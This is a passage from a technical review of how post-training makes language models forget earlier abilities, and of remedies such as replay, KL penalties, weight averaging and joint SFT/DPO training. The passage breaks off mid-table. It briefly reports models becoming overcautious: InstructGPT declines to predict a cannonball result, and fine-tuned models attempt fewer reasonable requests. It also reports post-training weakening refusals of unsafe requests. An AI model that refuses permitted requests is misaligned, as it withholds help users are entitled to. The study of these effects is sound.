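This correction may be too small, because it assumes that a lucky answer before training is no more likely than any other answer to be wrong afterwards. Questions that a model does not know before training are often ones that it still does not know later. If the model in the example guessed afresh at the same 400 questions both times, three quarters of its 100 lucky answers would turn wrong, so chance would explain 75 of the 80 losses. But a model does not really guess at random, and if it repeated its guesses, right or wrong, fewer answers would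 change. The corrected figures are better than raw counts but are still estimates.

### Losses and gains at each stage

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 released models and their starting checkpoints. Most belong to the Qwen2.5 family or derive from it, and a few come from Llama 3.1. The 12 benchmarks include MMLU, the science questions of ARC, and BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They cover about 100 subjects, which the team sorted into nine groups. All models could reason in writing before they answered. Base models also received worked examples that showed the answer format.

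The table gives the percentage of all questions lost and gained, after the correction for guessing. A range runs from the lowest to the highest total among the models in that row.

| Training | Models | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Further pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
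| Instruction tuning after code training | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 8.4–13.0 | 7.4–9.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ and R1 Distill, 7B to 32B | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning training from a mathematics model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
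| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, much data | seven models, 7B to 32B | 1.3–28.8 | 1.4–9.7 |

After instruction tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost the correct answer on 6.7% of the questions and gained it on 8.2%. Its average score rose by 1.5 points, which hides the losses.

The gains were mostly in mathematics, where instruction tuning added 14 to 22 points, depending on the model. Much of this probably comes from better use of what the base model had already learned, since instruction-tuned models respond well to the simple prompts that benchmarks use. The losses were mostly in the groups that Harmon and colleagues call Culture and Knowledge. Llama 3.1 lost 25.3 points in Culture and 20.6 in Knowledge, but only 5.9 in science and technology. These names are broader than the tests behind them. The Culture group has only two BBH tasks, on sports and film recommendations,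 and the Knowledge group includes a task that asks the model to count objects.

Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 8.5 of the 50.2 points it could have lost, or about 17%, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 6.7 of 72.3, or about 9%. Forgetting fell with size here, but it grew with size when Luo and colleagues taught models one narrow task after another. The difference may be due to the broad mixture of post-training data used for the Qwen2.5 models.

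The effects of reasoning training varied more. The s1.1 and LIMO models, which were trained on small datasets, changed little. The worst result in the last row is for OpenMath2, a mathematics model that lost 28.8 points, more than half of what it could have lost. Models trained heavily on code reasoning lost 15 to 18 points, while OpenThinker2, trained on a broader mixture, lost 2.9. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained these differences.

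Some of these losses are failures to answer in the required form, as when program code hid some models' answers about presidents. The code-reasoning models also sometimes gave a number when the test asked for the letter beside it, and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate such failures from lost knowledge.

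Random variation also adds to the count, because the models' word choice was partly random and even an unchanged model could answer the same question differently on another run. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, lost 1.3 points and gained 1.4. Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training changed it very little. If so, losses of one or two points may be close to the smallest the method can detect. Weaker models' answers are uncertain on more questions, so they probably vary more.

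### Changes that accuracy does not capture

A model can keep its knowledge and still become less useful, for example by refusing reasonable requests. Thede and colleagues designed CapTrack to measure such changes. It uses 28 existing benchmarks, adapted where necessary, to test three aspects of a model:

- **What it can do when prompted well.** This covers knowledge, reasoning, understanding of a given text, faithfulness to sources, and performance in other languages or with reworded questions.
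- **What it does by default.** This covers its willingness to answer, how much relevant information it gives, and the length and formatting of its answers.
- **How reliably it carries out a task.** This covers instructions, output formats, tools, long documents, citations and conversations of several turns.

They started from seven instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each on legal or medical data mixed with general data, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO, or both in sequence. They report each change as a percentage of the original model's score. Another language model judged the answers on 14 of the 52 measures, and the team repeated these judgements with ten different judges to check them.

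Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest losses. In a comparison under matched training conditions, it lowered scores by 12.7% on average, while DPO lowered them by 2.7%. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning recovered some of the losses. In the Llama models trained on legal data, supervised fine-tuning alone cut instruction following by 13.5%, but the loss was only 1.7% after DPO. Reinforcement learning on medium-sized models caused about as much average loss as DPO, though some models got worse at carrying out tasks.

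The damage from supervised fine-tuning varied greatly between model families. These are the average changes on legal data, in percent:

| Capability | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information covered | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |
| Instruction following | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

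After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. A developer who checked only MMLU-Pro would have missed the loss.

Not every change in the table is a loss for every user. Some people would prefer shorter answers with fewer lists, and Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs. A drop in instruction following or in performance in other languages is harder to defend. The developers had already aligned all seven models, so the experiment measures losses from further post-training and cannot measure losses from the original alignment.

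### Which losses come from alignment data?

Models can lose knowledge in training that contains little or no alignment data. Harmon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models lost 6.4 to 8.0 points after further pre-training on code, and 6.7 to 8.5 points after instruction tuning instead. Code training also brought smaller gains than instruction tuning. Most of the knowledge loss therefore looks like a general effect of training on new data, although the two kinds of training used different amounts of data.

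The choice of alignment data affects how much a model loses. Kim and colleagues divided Anthropic-HH into five equal parts according to how strongly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already favoured one answer in each pair, with extra weight on cases where it favoured the answer that people preferred. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each part. The copy trained on the part where the model's preferences were weakest lost 0.08 points of general capability, while the copy trained on the part where they were strongest lost 3.48. The second copy's accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones also rose less, by 1.75 points compared with 3.33 for the first.

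They attribute this to the size of the changes needed. Reversing a strong preference for the wrong answer takes large changes to the model's parameters, whereas more training on a pair where it already prefers the right answer mostly exaggerates that preference. The amount of data also matters. When trained on a random 5% of the harmlessness comparisons, Llama lost 1.1 points instead of 5.4, and still gained 7.0 points of preference accuracy, compared with 8.7 from the full set. A developer can therefore avoid much of the drop in this setting by using fewer or better-chosen pairs.

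The evidence on calibration is thinner. A well-calibrated model is, for example, right 70% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 70%. Harmon and colleagues record only whether each answer is correct, and CapTrack has no measure of calibration. Ouyang and colleagues provide indirect evidence from bias tests, in which the model assigns probabilities to two versions of a sentence. They score its uncertainty on a scale where 1 means that it finds both versions equally likely. On one test, Winogender, the largest model's score fell from 0.74 to 0.50 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 0.62 after reinforcement learning. The model ended up more certain than it was before fine-tuning, but neither version of the sentence is the correct one, so these scores can't show whether it was also overconfident more often.

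InstructGPT could be too cautious in ordinary conversation. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their own instructions, which told the people comparing answers to reward humility about what the model knows. If so, some of the caution came from the alignment data itself. They did not test this by retraining the model with different instructions.

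The evidence on variety of output has a similar gap. Thede and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning made the lengths of answers more uniform, but CapTrack does not measure how much a model's answers differ when a user repeats the same prompt, which is the kind of variety a user needs when asking for ten story ideas. Imitating any set of similar demonstrations could also make lengths more uniform, whatever the demonstrations teach about conduct.

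Willingness to answer changed in both directions. After supervised fine-tuning on legal data, the Gemma models became 54.9% less likely to attempt requests that left out some information, and the Llama models 17.5% less likely. After DPO, the Llama models refused 7.1% fewer unsafe requests. To find out whether the specialised data was responsible, Thede and colleagues repeated the training on medium-sized models with a general dataset of instructions and preferences. These models refused fewer unsafe requests than they did after training on legal data, while other behaviours changed in no consistent direction. Post-training can therefore weaken a model's refusals even when the data is not specialised.

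## Does mixing pre-training data into alignment training prevent the loss?

Adding pre-training text to alignment training prevents much of the loss of abilities learned in pre-training, usually without weakening the alignment much. The evidence is stronger for the general ability to predict text than for particular skills such as translation. Adding this text, known as replay, puts the pre-training objective back into the alignment training objective, which otherwise omits it.

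### Adding the old loss back

In its simplest form, replay minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{old}}(\theta),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old loss counts. Developers estimate the old loss by putting some pre-training passages into each batch of training data. If a share $p$ of the batch is old text, this amounts to $\lambda = p/(1-p)$. Equal amounts of old and new text give $\lambda = 1$, and 1% old text gives about 0.01.

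In the earlier two-parameter example, where the old loss is steep in $x$ and nearly flat in $y$, the minimum of the combined loss lies at

$$x = \frac{1}{1+10\lambda}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1+0.1\lambda}.$$

| $\lambda$ | Final position | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no replay) | (1, 1) | 0.00 | 5.05 |
| 0.1 | (0.50, 0.99) | 0.13 | 1.30 |
| 1 | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 10 | (0.01, 0.50) | 0.62 | 0.01 |

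With $\lambda = 1$, the old loss falls from 5.05 to 0.08. The new loss ends at 0.42, compared with 1 at the start of alignment and 0 without replay. Replay therefore loses 42% of the improvement on the new task but prevents 98% of the damage to the old one. The model still moves most of the way in $y$, where movement adds little to the old loss, and hardly moves in $x$.

Stopping training early works less well than replay. Without replay, the model moves along the diagonal, and by the time the new loss has fallen to 0.42, the old loss is 0.63, nearly eight times as high as with replay. A penalty on the distance from the starting point keeps the model on the same diagonal, so it does no better than stopping early. Replay works better because the old text contains information about which directions raise the old loss.

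### Replay in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used replay to repair the losses that reinforcement learning had caused in InstructGPT. Their method, PPO-ptx, adds updates on pre-training text to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\!\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big].$$

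The first average is the ordinary RLHF objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, taken over prompts $x$ from OpenAI's customers and the model's own answers $y$. In the last term, $z$ is a passage of pre-training text and $\log \pi(z)$ is the log-probability the model assigns to it. This is the pre-training loss with its sign reversed, so $\gamma$ has the same role as $\lambda$. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives plain PPO.

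They set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8. Rewards and log-probabilities have different scales, so this value of $\gamma$ does not mean that pre-training text counted 28 times as much as the reward. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one answer, and used eight times as many pre-training examples, or about two million. The whole run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-3.

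These are the largest model's scores when the prompt included worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Replay brought the first three scores back to GPT-3's level or above, and recovered about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. It helped less when the prompt contained no examples. The SQuADv2 score was still 59.9, compared with 64.3 for GPT-3, and the DROP score was 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3 and 13.1 for plain PPO. The DROP score was already down to 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning alone, so most of that loss probably occurred before reinforcement learning began.

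Replay during supervised fine-tuning did not prevent losses in the next stage. PPO and PPO-ptx both started from a model whose supervised fine-tuning had included 10% pre-training data, but performance still fell under plain PPO. Longer training also reduced the benefit of replay. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the number of episodes for the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

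#### What replay cost

Raters liked answers from the plain PPO and PPO-ptx models about equally. The clearest drawback of PPO-ptx was lower truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the largest model gave true and informative answers 75% of the time after plain PPO and 69% after PPO-ptx. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52% and 29%. Both versions still scored higher than GPT-3 of the same size.

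One possible reason is that web text repeats the misconceptions, so training on it again partly restores them. Replay preserves what the model learned from the old text, including habits that alignment is meant to remove. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they suggest filtering the pre-training data before mixing it in.

#### Why a stronger KL penalty did not do the same

Raising $\beta$ is simpler than mixing in pre-training data, because the formula already contains a penalty for drift, but it worked less well. Ouyang and colleagues tried it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with $\gamma$ at zero and the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even at $\beta = 2$, a hundred times the usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Setting $\gamma$ to 20 or more restored both scores and lowered the reward much less.

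The likely explanation is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, and a model can stay close to GPT-3 on those answers while changing a great deal on other text. A KL penalty computed on old text works well. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty holding the model's predictions on replayed text near their original values led to slightly less forgetting than ordinary next-token training on the same text.

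### How much old text is enough?

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how forgetting depends on the share of pre-training text replayed during fine-tuning. They pre-trained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, such as emails, court documents and mathematics problems. Across 1,500 runs, the fine-tuning sets held between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and the replayed share ranged from 0% to 5%. They measured forgetting as the rise in pre-training loss by the point in fine-tuning when the model best predicted unseen text of the new kind.

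The law they fitted is

$$L_{\text{old}}^{\text{after}} = L_{\text{old}}^{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

$D$ is the number of tokens in the fine-tuning set, $N$ is the number of parameters and $p$ is the replayed share. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text, and $\beta$ here is unrelated to the KL penalty. With more fine-tuning data, the model takes more training steps to reach its best point, so it forgets more. Larger models forget less. Replay reduces forgetting as much as multiplying the number of parameters by $1+Bp$ would.

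#### A worked example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the 41-million-parameter model on 30 million tokens of scientific preprints. The fitted constants are $\alpha = 0.74$, $\beta = 0.30$, $A = 1523$, $B = 544$ and $E = 0.06$. Bethune and colleagues do not state the units, but plain counts of parameters and tokens give sensible values. Without replay, the predicted rise in the old loss is

$$1523 \times \frac{(3\times 10^7)^{0.30}}{(4.1\times 10^7)^{0.74}} + 0.06 \approx 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68.$$

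A rise of this size roughly halves the probability that the model typically gives to the true next token. With 1% old text, $1 + Bp$ is 6.44, so the model should forget like one more than six times its size. The first term shrinks by a factor of $6.44^{0.74} \approx 4$, and the total rise is 0.22. The same calculation gives these predictions for other cases, all with 30 million fine-tuning tokens:

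| Replayed share | Preprints, 41M parameters | Mathematics, 41M | Preprints, 1.27B | Mathematics, 1.27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.68 | 1.82 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Bethune and colleagues conclude that mixing in 1% pre-training data is enough to prevent forgetting. According to their own scaling law, this is nearly true for the larger model but somewhat overstated for the smallest, which still forgets noticeably when trained on preprints. Training on mathematics problems, which least resemble web text, causes the most forgetting without pre-training data, and adding that data helps most there.

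No amount of replay removes the constant $E$. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pre-training, so continuing to train on pre-training text alone would also have raised the loss a little.

The law predicts the total loss to within about 0.5% on average, but it predicts the rise in loss less precisely because the rise is a small part of the total. When Bethune and colleagues fitted the law only to their smaller models and datasets, it still predicted the loss for the larger ones to within 0.83%. However, alignment runs can be far larger than the runs used to test the law. Supervised fine-tuning in the pipeline of Tice and colleagues used more than a hundred times as many tokens as the largest dataset in those tests.

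#### Why so little can suffice

The two-parameter example would not lead anyone to expect this. There, 1% replay lowers the old loss only from 5.05 to about 4.2, because the new loss has a single minimum and a weak pull barely moves the model away from it. But suppose that the new task only requires the two parameters to add up to 2:

$$L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(x + y - 2)^2.$$

Every point on the line $x + y = 2$ now fits the new task perfectly. Training without replay still goes from the origin to $(1,1)$, where the old loss is 5.05. With 1% replay and enough steps, it ends near $(0.02, 1.98)$, where the old loss is 0.20 and the new loss is almost zero. When many solutions fit the new data equally well, even a small weight on the old loss can determine which one training reaches.

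Language models are probably closer to this second case. That also fits Bethune and colleagues' finding that replay hardly affected the loss on new text and sometimes lowered it. For instance, when the models had only 900,000 tokens of emails to learn from, they overfitted less if the mixture still included some web text.

There is also some evidence from a larger model. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) in which a small amount of replay kept losses close to negligible while models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters continued pre-training on new text. Like the runs of Bethune and colleagues, this experiment trained models to predict the next token in documents, not to raise a reward.

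### A less favourable test

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) tested replay during alignment itself in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They first trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model with public pre-training data, to follow instructions. For the alignment stage, they had the model write 32 answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model scored highest. They then repeated the fine-tuning with random pre-training text mixed in, using between a quarter and four times as much of it as alignment data.

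Lin and colleagues compared replay with model averaging, which interpolates between the model's parameters before and after alignment. They judged each method by how much ability it preserved at a given reward. Replay did better on reading comprehension, but model averaging did better on common-sense questions and translation, even though it used no pre-training data.

They suspect that the replayed text covered too little of the pre-training corpus to preserve every ability. They put the coverage at about 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another. Their token counts imply a higher but still small share, since four times 400 million tokens is 1.6 billion, or 0.13% of a corpus of 1.2 trillion.

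Low coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because replay worked for Bethune and colleagues despite it. In one of their runs, the model reached its best point after seeing only about 600,000 replayed tokens, which is at most about 0.01% of its pre-training data. Lin and colleagues replayed thousands of times as much text, and replayed text made up four fifths of the data in their heaviest mixture.

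The two teams measured different things, which could explain much of the disagreement. Bethune and colleagues report the average loss on pre-training text, which replay directly lowers. This average depends mostly on common patterns, which even a small random sample contains. A skill that appears in few documents, such as translation from French, could decline without changing the average much. The same may be true of individual facts, which replay only partly preserved in Zheng and colleagues' biography experiment.

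The comparisons also differed. Bethune and colleagues compared replay with no replay, whereas Lin and colleagues compared it with model averaging, so replay could help substantially and still come second. Lin and colleagues' baseline may also favour averaging, because they measured losses relative to the instruction-tuned model, and averaging moves the parameters directly back towards that model. Training on random web text pulls the parameters towards the base model instead, and may do little to preserve what instruction tuning added.

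Training settings could also matter, because *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that even with replay, forgetting depends on model size, the amount of data and the learning rates. A run that recorded both the pre-training loss and the benchmark scores would show whether rare skills decline while the average holds steady. Until someone does this, a developer who replays 1% of old text should test the skills that users need.

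### Mixing demonstrations with preferences

Forgetting also happens within post-training, when preference training follows supervised fine-tuning or the reverse. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, propose training on both kinds of data at once. The combined loss has the same form as replay:

$$L_{\text{mix}} = \lambda L_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{SFT}}.$$

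They argue that sequential training never minimises this sum, because each stage uses only one of its terms. DPO limits drift from a reference model only on the preference data, so it does little to protect what the model learned from other prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had the same problem with their KL penalty.

Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets the harm is permanent. They study a simplified model with fixed internal features, trained first with DPO and then with supervised fine-tuning for the same number of steps. However long both stages run, the combined loss stays above its minimum by an amount that does not shrink. They prove only that such datasets exist, not that they are typical, and the training order they study is the reverse of the usual one.

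Computing both losses at every step is expensive. With Pythia-1B, a small public model, it increased running time by more than half. Fernando and colleagues therefore offer two cheaper methods:

- **ALRIGHT** chooses one loss at random for each step, DPO with probability $\lambda$ and supervised fine-tuning otherwise. On average this follows the combined loss, and they prove that in their simplified model the gap to the minimum shrinks towards zero as training continues.
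- **MAXRIGHT** works on whichever loss is further from its best achievable value, after weighting by $\lambda$. It needs an estimate of both best values in advance.

They tested these methods on Llama-3-8B with a public set of instruction examples and a version of Anthropic-HH. GPT-4-Turbo judged how often the model's answers beat the reference answers in the preference data. The win rates, in percent, for three divisions of the training were:

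| Method | Mostly demonstrations | Equal | Mostly preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Both losses at every step | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

Joint training raised the win rate by 19 to 31 points but had a much smaller effect on general knowledge. MMLU scores ranged from 72.7 to 73.2 after sequential training and from 72.3 to 75.5 after joint training. Fernando and colleagues write that their two methods consistently beat the alternatives on MMLU, but each method scored below sequential training in one of the three divisions.

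The experiment is therefore good evidence that mixing preserves what the model learns during post-training, but weak evidence that it preserves what the model learned earlier, since none of the mixtures contained pre-training text. A second stage also does not always do harm. In experiments by Thede and colleagues, DPO after supervised fine-tuning recovered some of the earlier losses.

Harmon and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Wang and colleagues, unified fine-tuning, which combines instruction tuning and preference training in a single objective. Developers also mix old post-training data into new fine-tuning. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super on new data mixed with the model's public post-training data and examples that the original model had generated.

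## What limits the loss when the pre-training data cannot be reused?

Developers who align a published model often cannot replay its pre-training text because its makers never released it, but they do have the starting model. Most methods therefore keep the new model's parameters or answers close to those of the starting model, while others change the alignment data. Keeping the new model close usually also reduces what it gains from alignment. Training on the model's own answers has avoided much of the forgetting without reducing those gains, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

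### Holding the parameters in place

The simplest method adds a penalty on the distance from the starting parameters $\theta_0$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2.$$

Penalising the square of each parameter's change treats all parameters equally, whether or not the pre-training loss depends on them. A common variant penalises the absolute size of each change instead, which tends to leave many parameters unchanged.

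Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, charges more for moving the parameters that mattered most to the old task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta_0}(z)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

$F_i$ is the Fisher information of parameter $i$, and $z$ is a passage of old text. If a small change to a parameter barely alters the model's predictions, its $F_i$ is close to zero, so the parameter can change almost freely. Hou and colleagues describe the Bayesian idea behind such penalties: the beliefs formed from earlier data become the prior for the next task.

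In the two-parameter example, the old loss has a curvature of 10 in $x$ and 0.1 in $y$. Using these values as the importances makes the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(10x^2 + 0.1y^2)$, which is exactly $\lambda L_{\text{old}}$. A penalty that uses the true curvature therefore gives the same solution as replay, without any old text in the training batches.

This cannot be done exactly for real models, because their old loss is only approximately quadratic and their full curvature matrix is too large to use. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the matrix would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Elastic weight consolidation keeps only one curvature value per parameter and ignores how parameters interact.

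Rotating the old loss by 45 degrees makes it steep along $x + y$ and nearly flat along $x - y$. Both parameters then have the same importance, 5.05, so a penalty with one number per parameter is equally strong in the steep and flat directions. If the new task's minimum is at $(1, 0)$, replay with $\lambda = 1$ ends with a new loss of 0.21 and an old loss of 0.04, while the penalty ends with 0.35 and 0.07, worse on both. Estimating the importances also requires some old text, or text generated by the starting model.

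Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the form of the change instead of penalising its size. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 8$, the developer trains about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But nothing in the formula steers the correction towards directions in which the old loss is flat, and the model can still move far along the directions that remain. When Palit and colleagues removed just the largest direction from the change to each matrix of OLMo 2, most of the forgotten facts came back. A change of very low rank can therefore do much of the harm.

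### Holding the answers in place

Two models with quite different parameters can give nearly the same answers, so a developer may prefer to penalise changes in the answers rather than in the parameters. The KL penalty in RLHF does this by subtracting a small multiple of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)\big)$ from the reward for each answer $y$ that the model writes during training. If the starting model gave an answer a probability of 1% and the new model gives it 10%, the logarithm is about 2.3. With the weight of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by about 0.05.

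Distillation treats the starting model as a teacher and penalises differences between the two models' output probabilities. Lin and colleagues used the squared difference, which in terms of a loss gives

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert \pi_\theta(x) - \pi_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

Both penalties protect the model's behaviour only on the prompts where the developer computes them, which probably limited the KL penalty in InstructGPT. A developer can protect behaviour on a wider range of prompts by having the starting model write varied text to replace the missing data. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 method of this kind, self-synthesised rehearsal.

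### Averaging the two models

Model averaging needs no change to the training at all. The developer aligns the model as usual, obtains parameters $\theta_1$, and then takes a point on the line between the two models:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

Changing $\alpha$ requires no retraining, so the developer can try many values and choose one by testing. These are the results in the two-parameter example:

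| Method | Final position | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | (1, 1) | 0.00 | 5.05 |
| Equal penalty on all movement, $\lambda = 1$ | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| Averaging, $\alpha = 0.5$ | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| Averaging, $\alpha = 0.2$ | (0.20, 0.20) | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Penalty weighted by true curvature, $\lambda = 1$ | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Averaging halfway ends at the same point as the equal penalty. Training without protection also passes through that point on its way to $(1,1)$, so in this example averaging is no better than stopping early.

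### A comparison during alignment

Averaging did better than that on a real model. Lin and colleagues compared most of these methods on OpenLLaMA-3B, using the alignment procedure from their replay test. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and translation fell throughout, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

The team tried early stopping, both penalties on parameter change, LoRA, distillation, averaging the parameters after training, and keeping a moving average of them during training. Each method reduced forgetting but lowered the reward. Over a range of settings for each method, averaging after training preserved more ability at a given reward than nearly every alternative. A separate comparison with a KL penalty, using PPO, gave a similar result. The methods tried did not include elastic weight consolidation.

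Lin and colleagues explain the result with a simple classifier whose features each fail with probability $p$. Two models, trained on different tasks, each use $n$ features, of which $n_o$ are common to both. Let $\xi$ be the accuracy that averaging adds, taken over both tasks. Write $s$ for $(1-p)\sqrt{n}$. The difference between the value of $\xi$ for two similar tasks and for two unrelated ones is

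$$\xi_{\text{similar}} - \xi_{\text{unrelated}} = F_p\!\left(s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + n_o/n}}\right) - F_p(s),$$

where $F_p$ is a cumulative distribution function and so never falls as its argument grows. If the models use identical features, the two terms are equal and the difference is zero. If they share none, the first argument is $\sqrt{2}$ times the second. Averaging therefore helps most when the tasks are alike but the two models have solved them with different features, because a more varied set of features is less likely to fail all at once.

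If the analogy between this classifier and a language model holds, averaging should help most in the lower layers, because they represent things such as word meanings, which alignment and ordinary language tasks both need. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the lowest group raised both the reward and the scores on the other tasks.

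#### A separate ratio for each group of layers

This suggested using a different averaging ratio for each group of layers, which the researchers call heterogeneous model averaging. For $K$ groups, they choose ratios $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ that maximise the reward while keeping their mean at a chosen $\alpha$. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, they have the aligned model write answers and pick the ratios under which the averaged model gives those answers the highest probability. With three groups, this beat plain averaging in their tests with several alignment methods. Six or nine groups did slightly worse than three, probably because the extra ratios overfitted the reward.

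They also tested it on Zephyr-7B-β, a version of Mistral-7B aligned with DPO. They set the mean ratio to 0.2, which by their formula gives the aligned model only a fifth of the weight. These are the scores before and after averaging:

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | After averaging by groups |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 37.5 | 38.9 |
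| Common sense | 66.3 | 66.6 |
| French to English translation | 36.6 | 37.2 |

The rise in the win rate is surprising, because a ratio of 0.2 in the two-parameter example loses most of the improvement. But the gains are small, and on a similar model built from Google's Gemma the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%. The GPT-4 test compared the method only with the unaveraged model. When a public preference model judged the Mistral-based models instead of GPT-4, averaging by groups also beat plain averaging.

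Lin and colleagues did this work in 2023 and 2024, and their ranking comes mainly from one small model. The newer experiments below vary where the training data comes from or how it is selected, but they do not test averaging, so they neither confirm nor overturn the ranking.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less than imitation?

Two teams reported in 2025 that it does, and both attributed the difference to on-policy data, meaning examples the model being trained has just produced. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following instructions, answering MMLU questions, or solving Countdown puzzles, which involve reaching a target number by arithmetic. They then measured accuracy on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics test and two safety tests.

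For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The table gives the change in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative loss means the other tasks improved slightly.

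| Model and training task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
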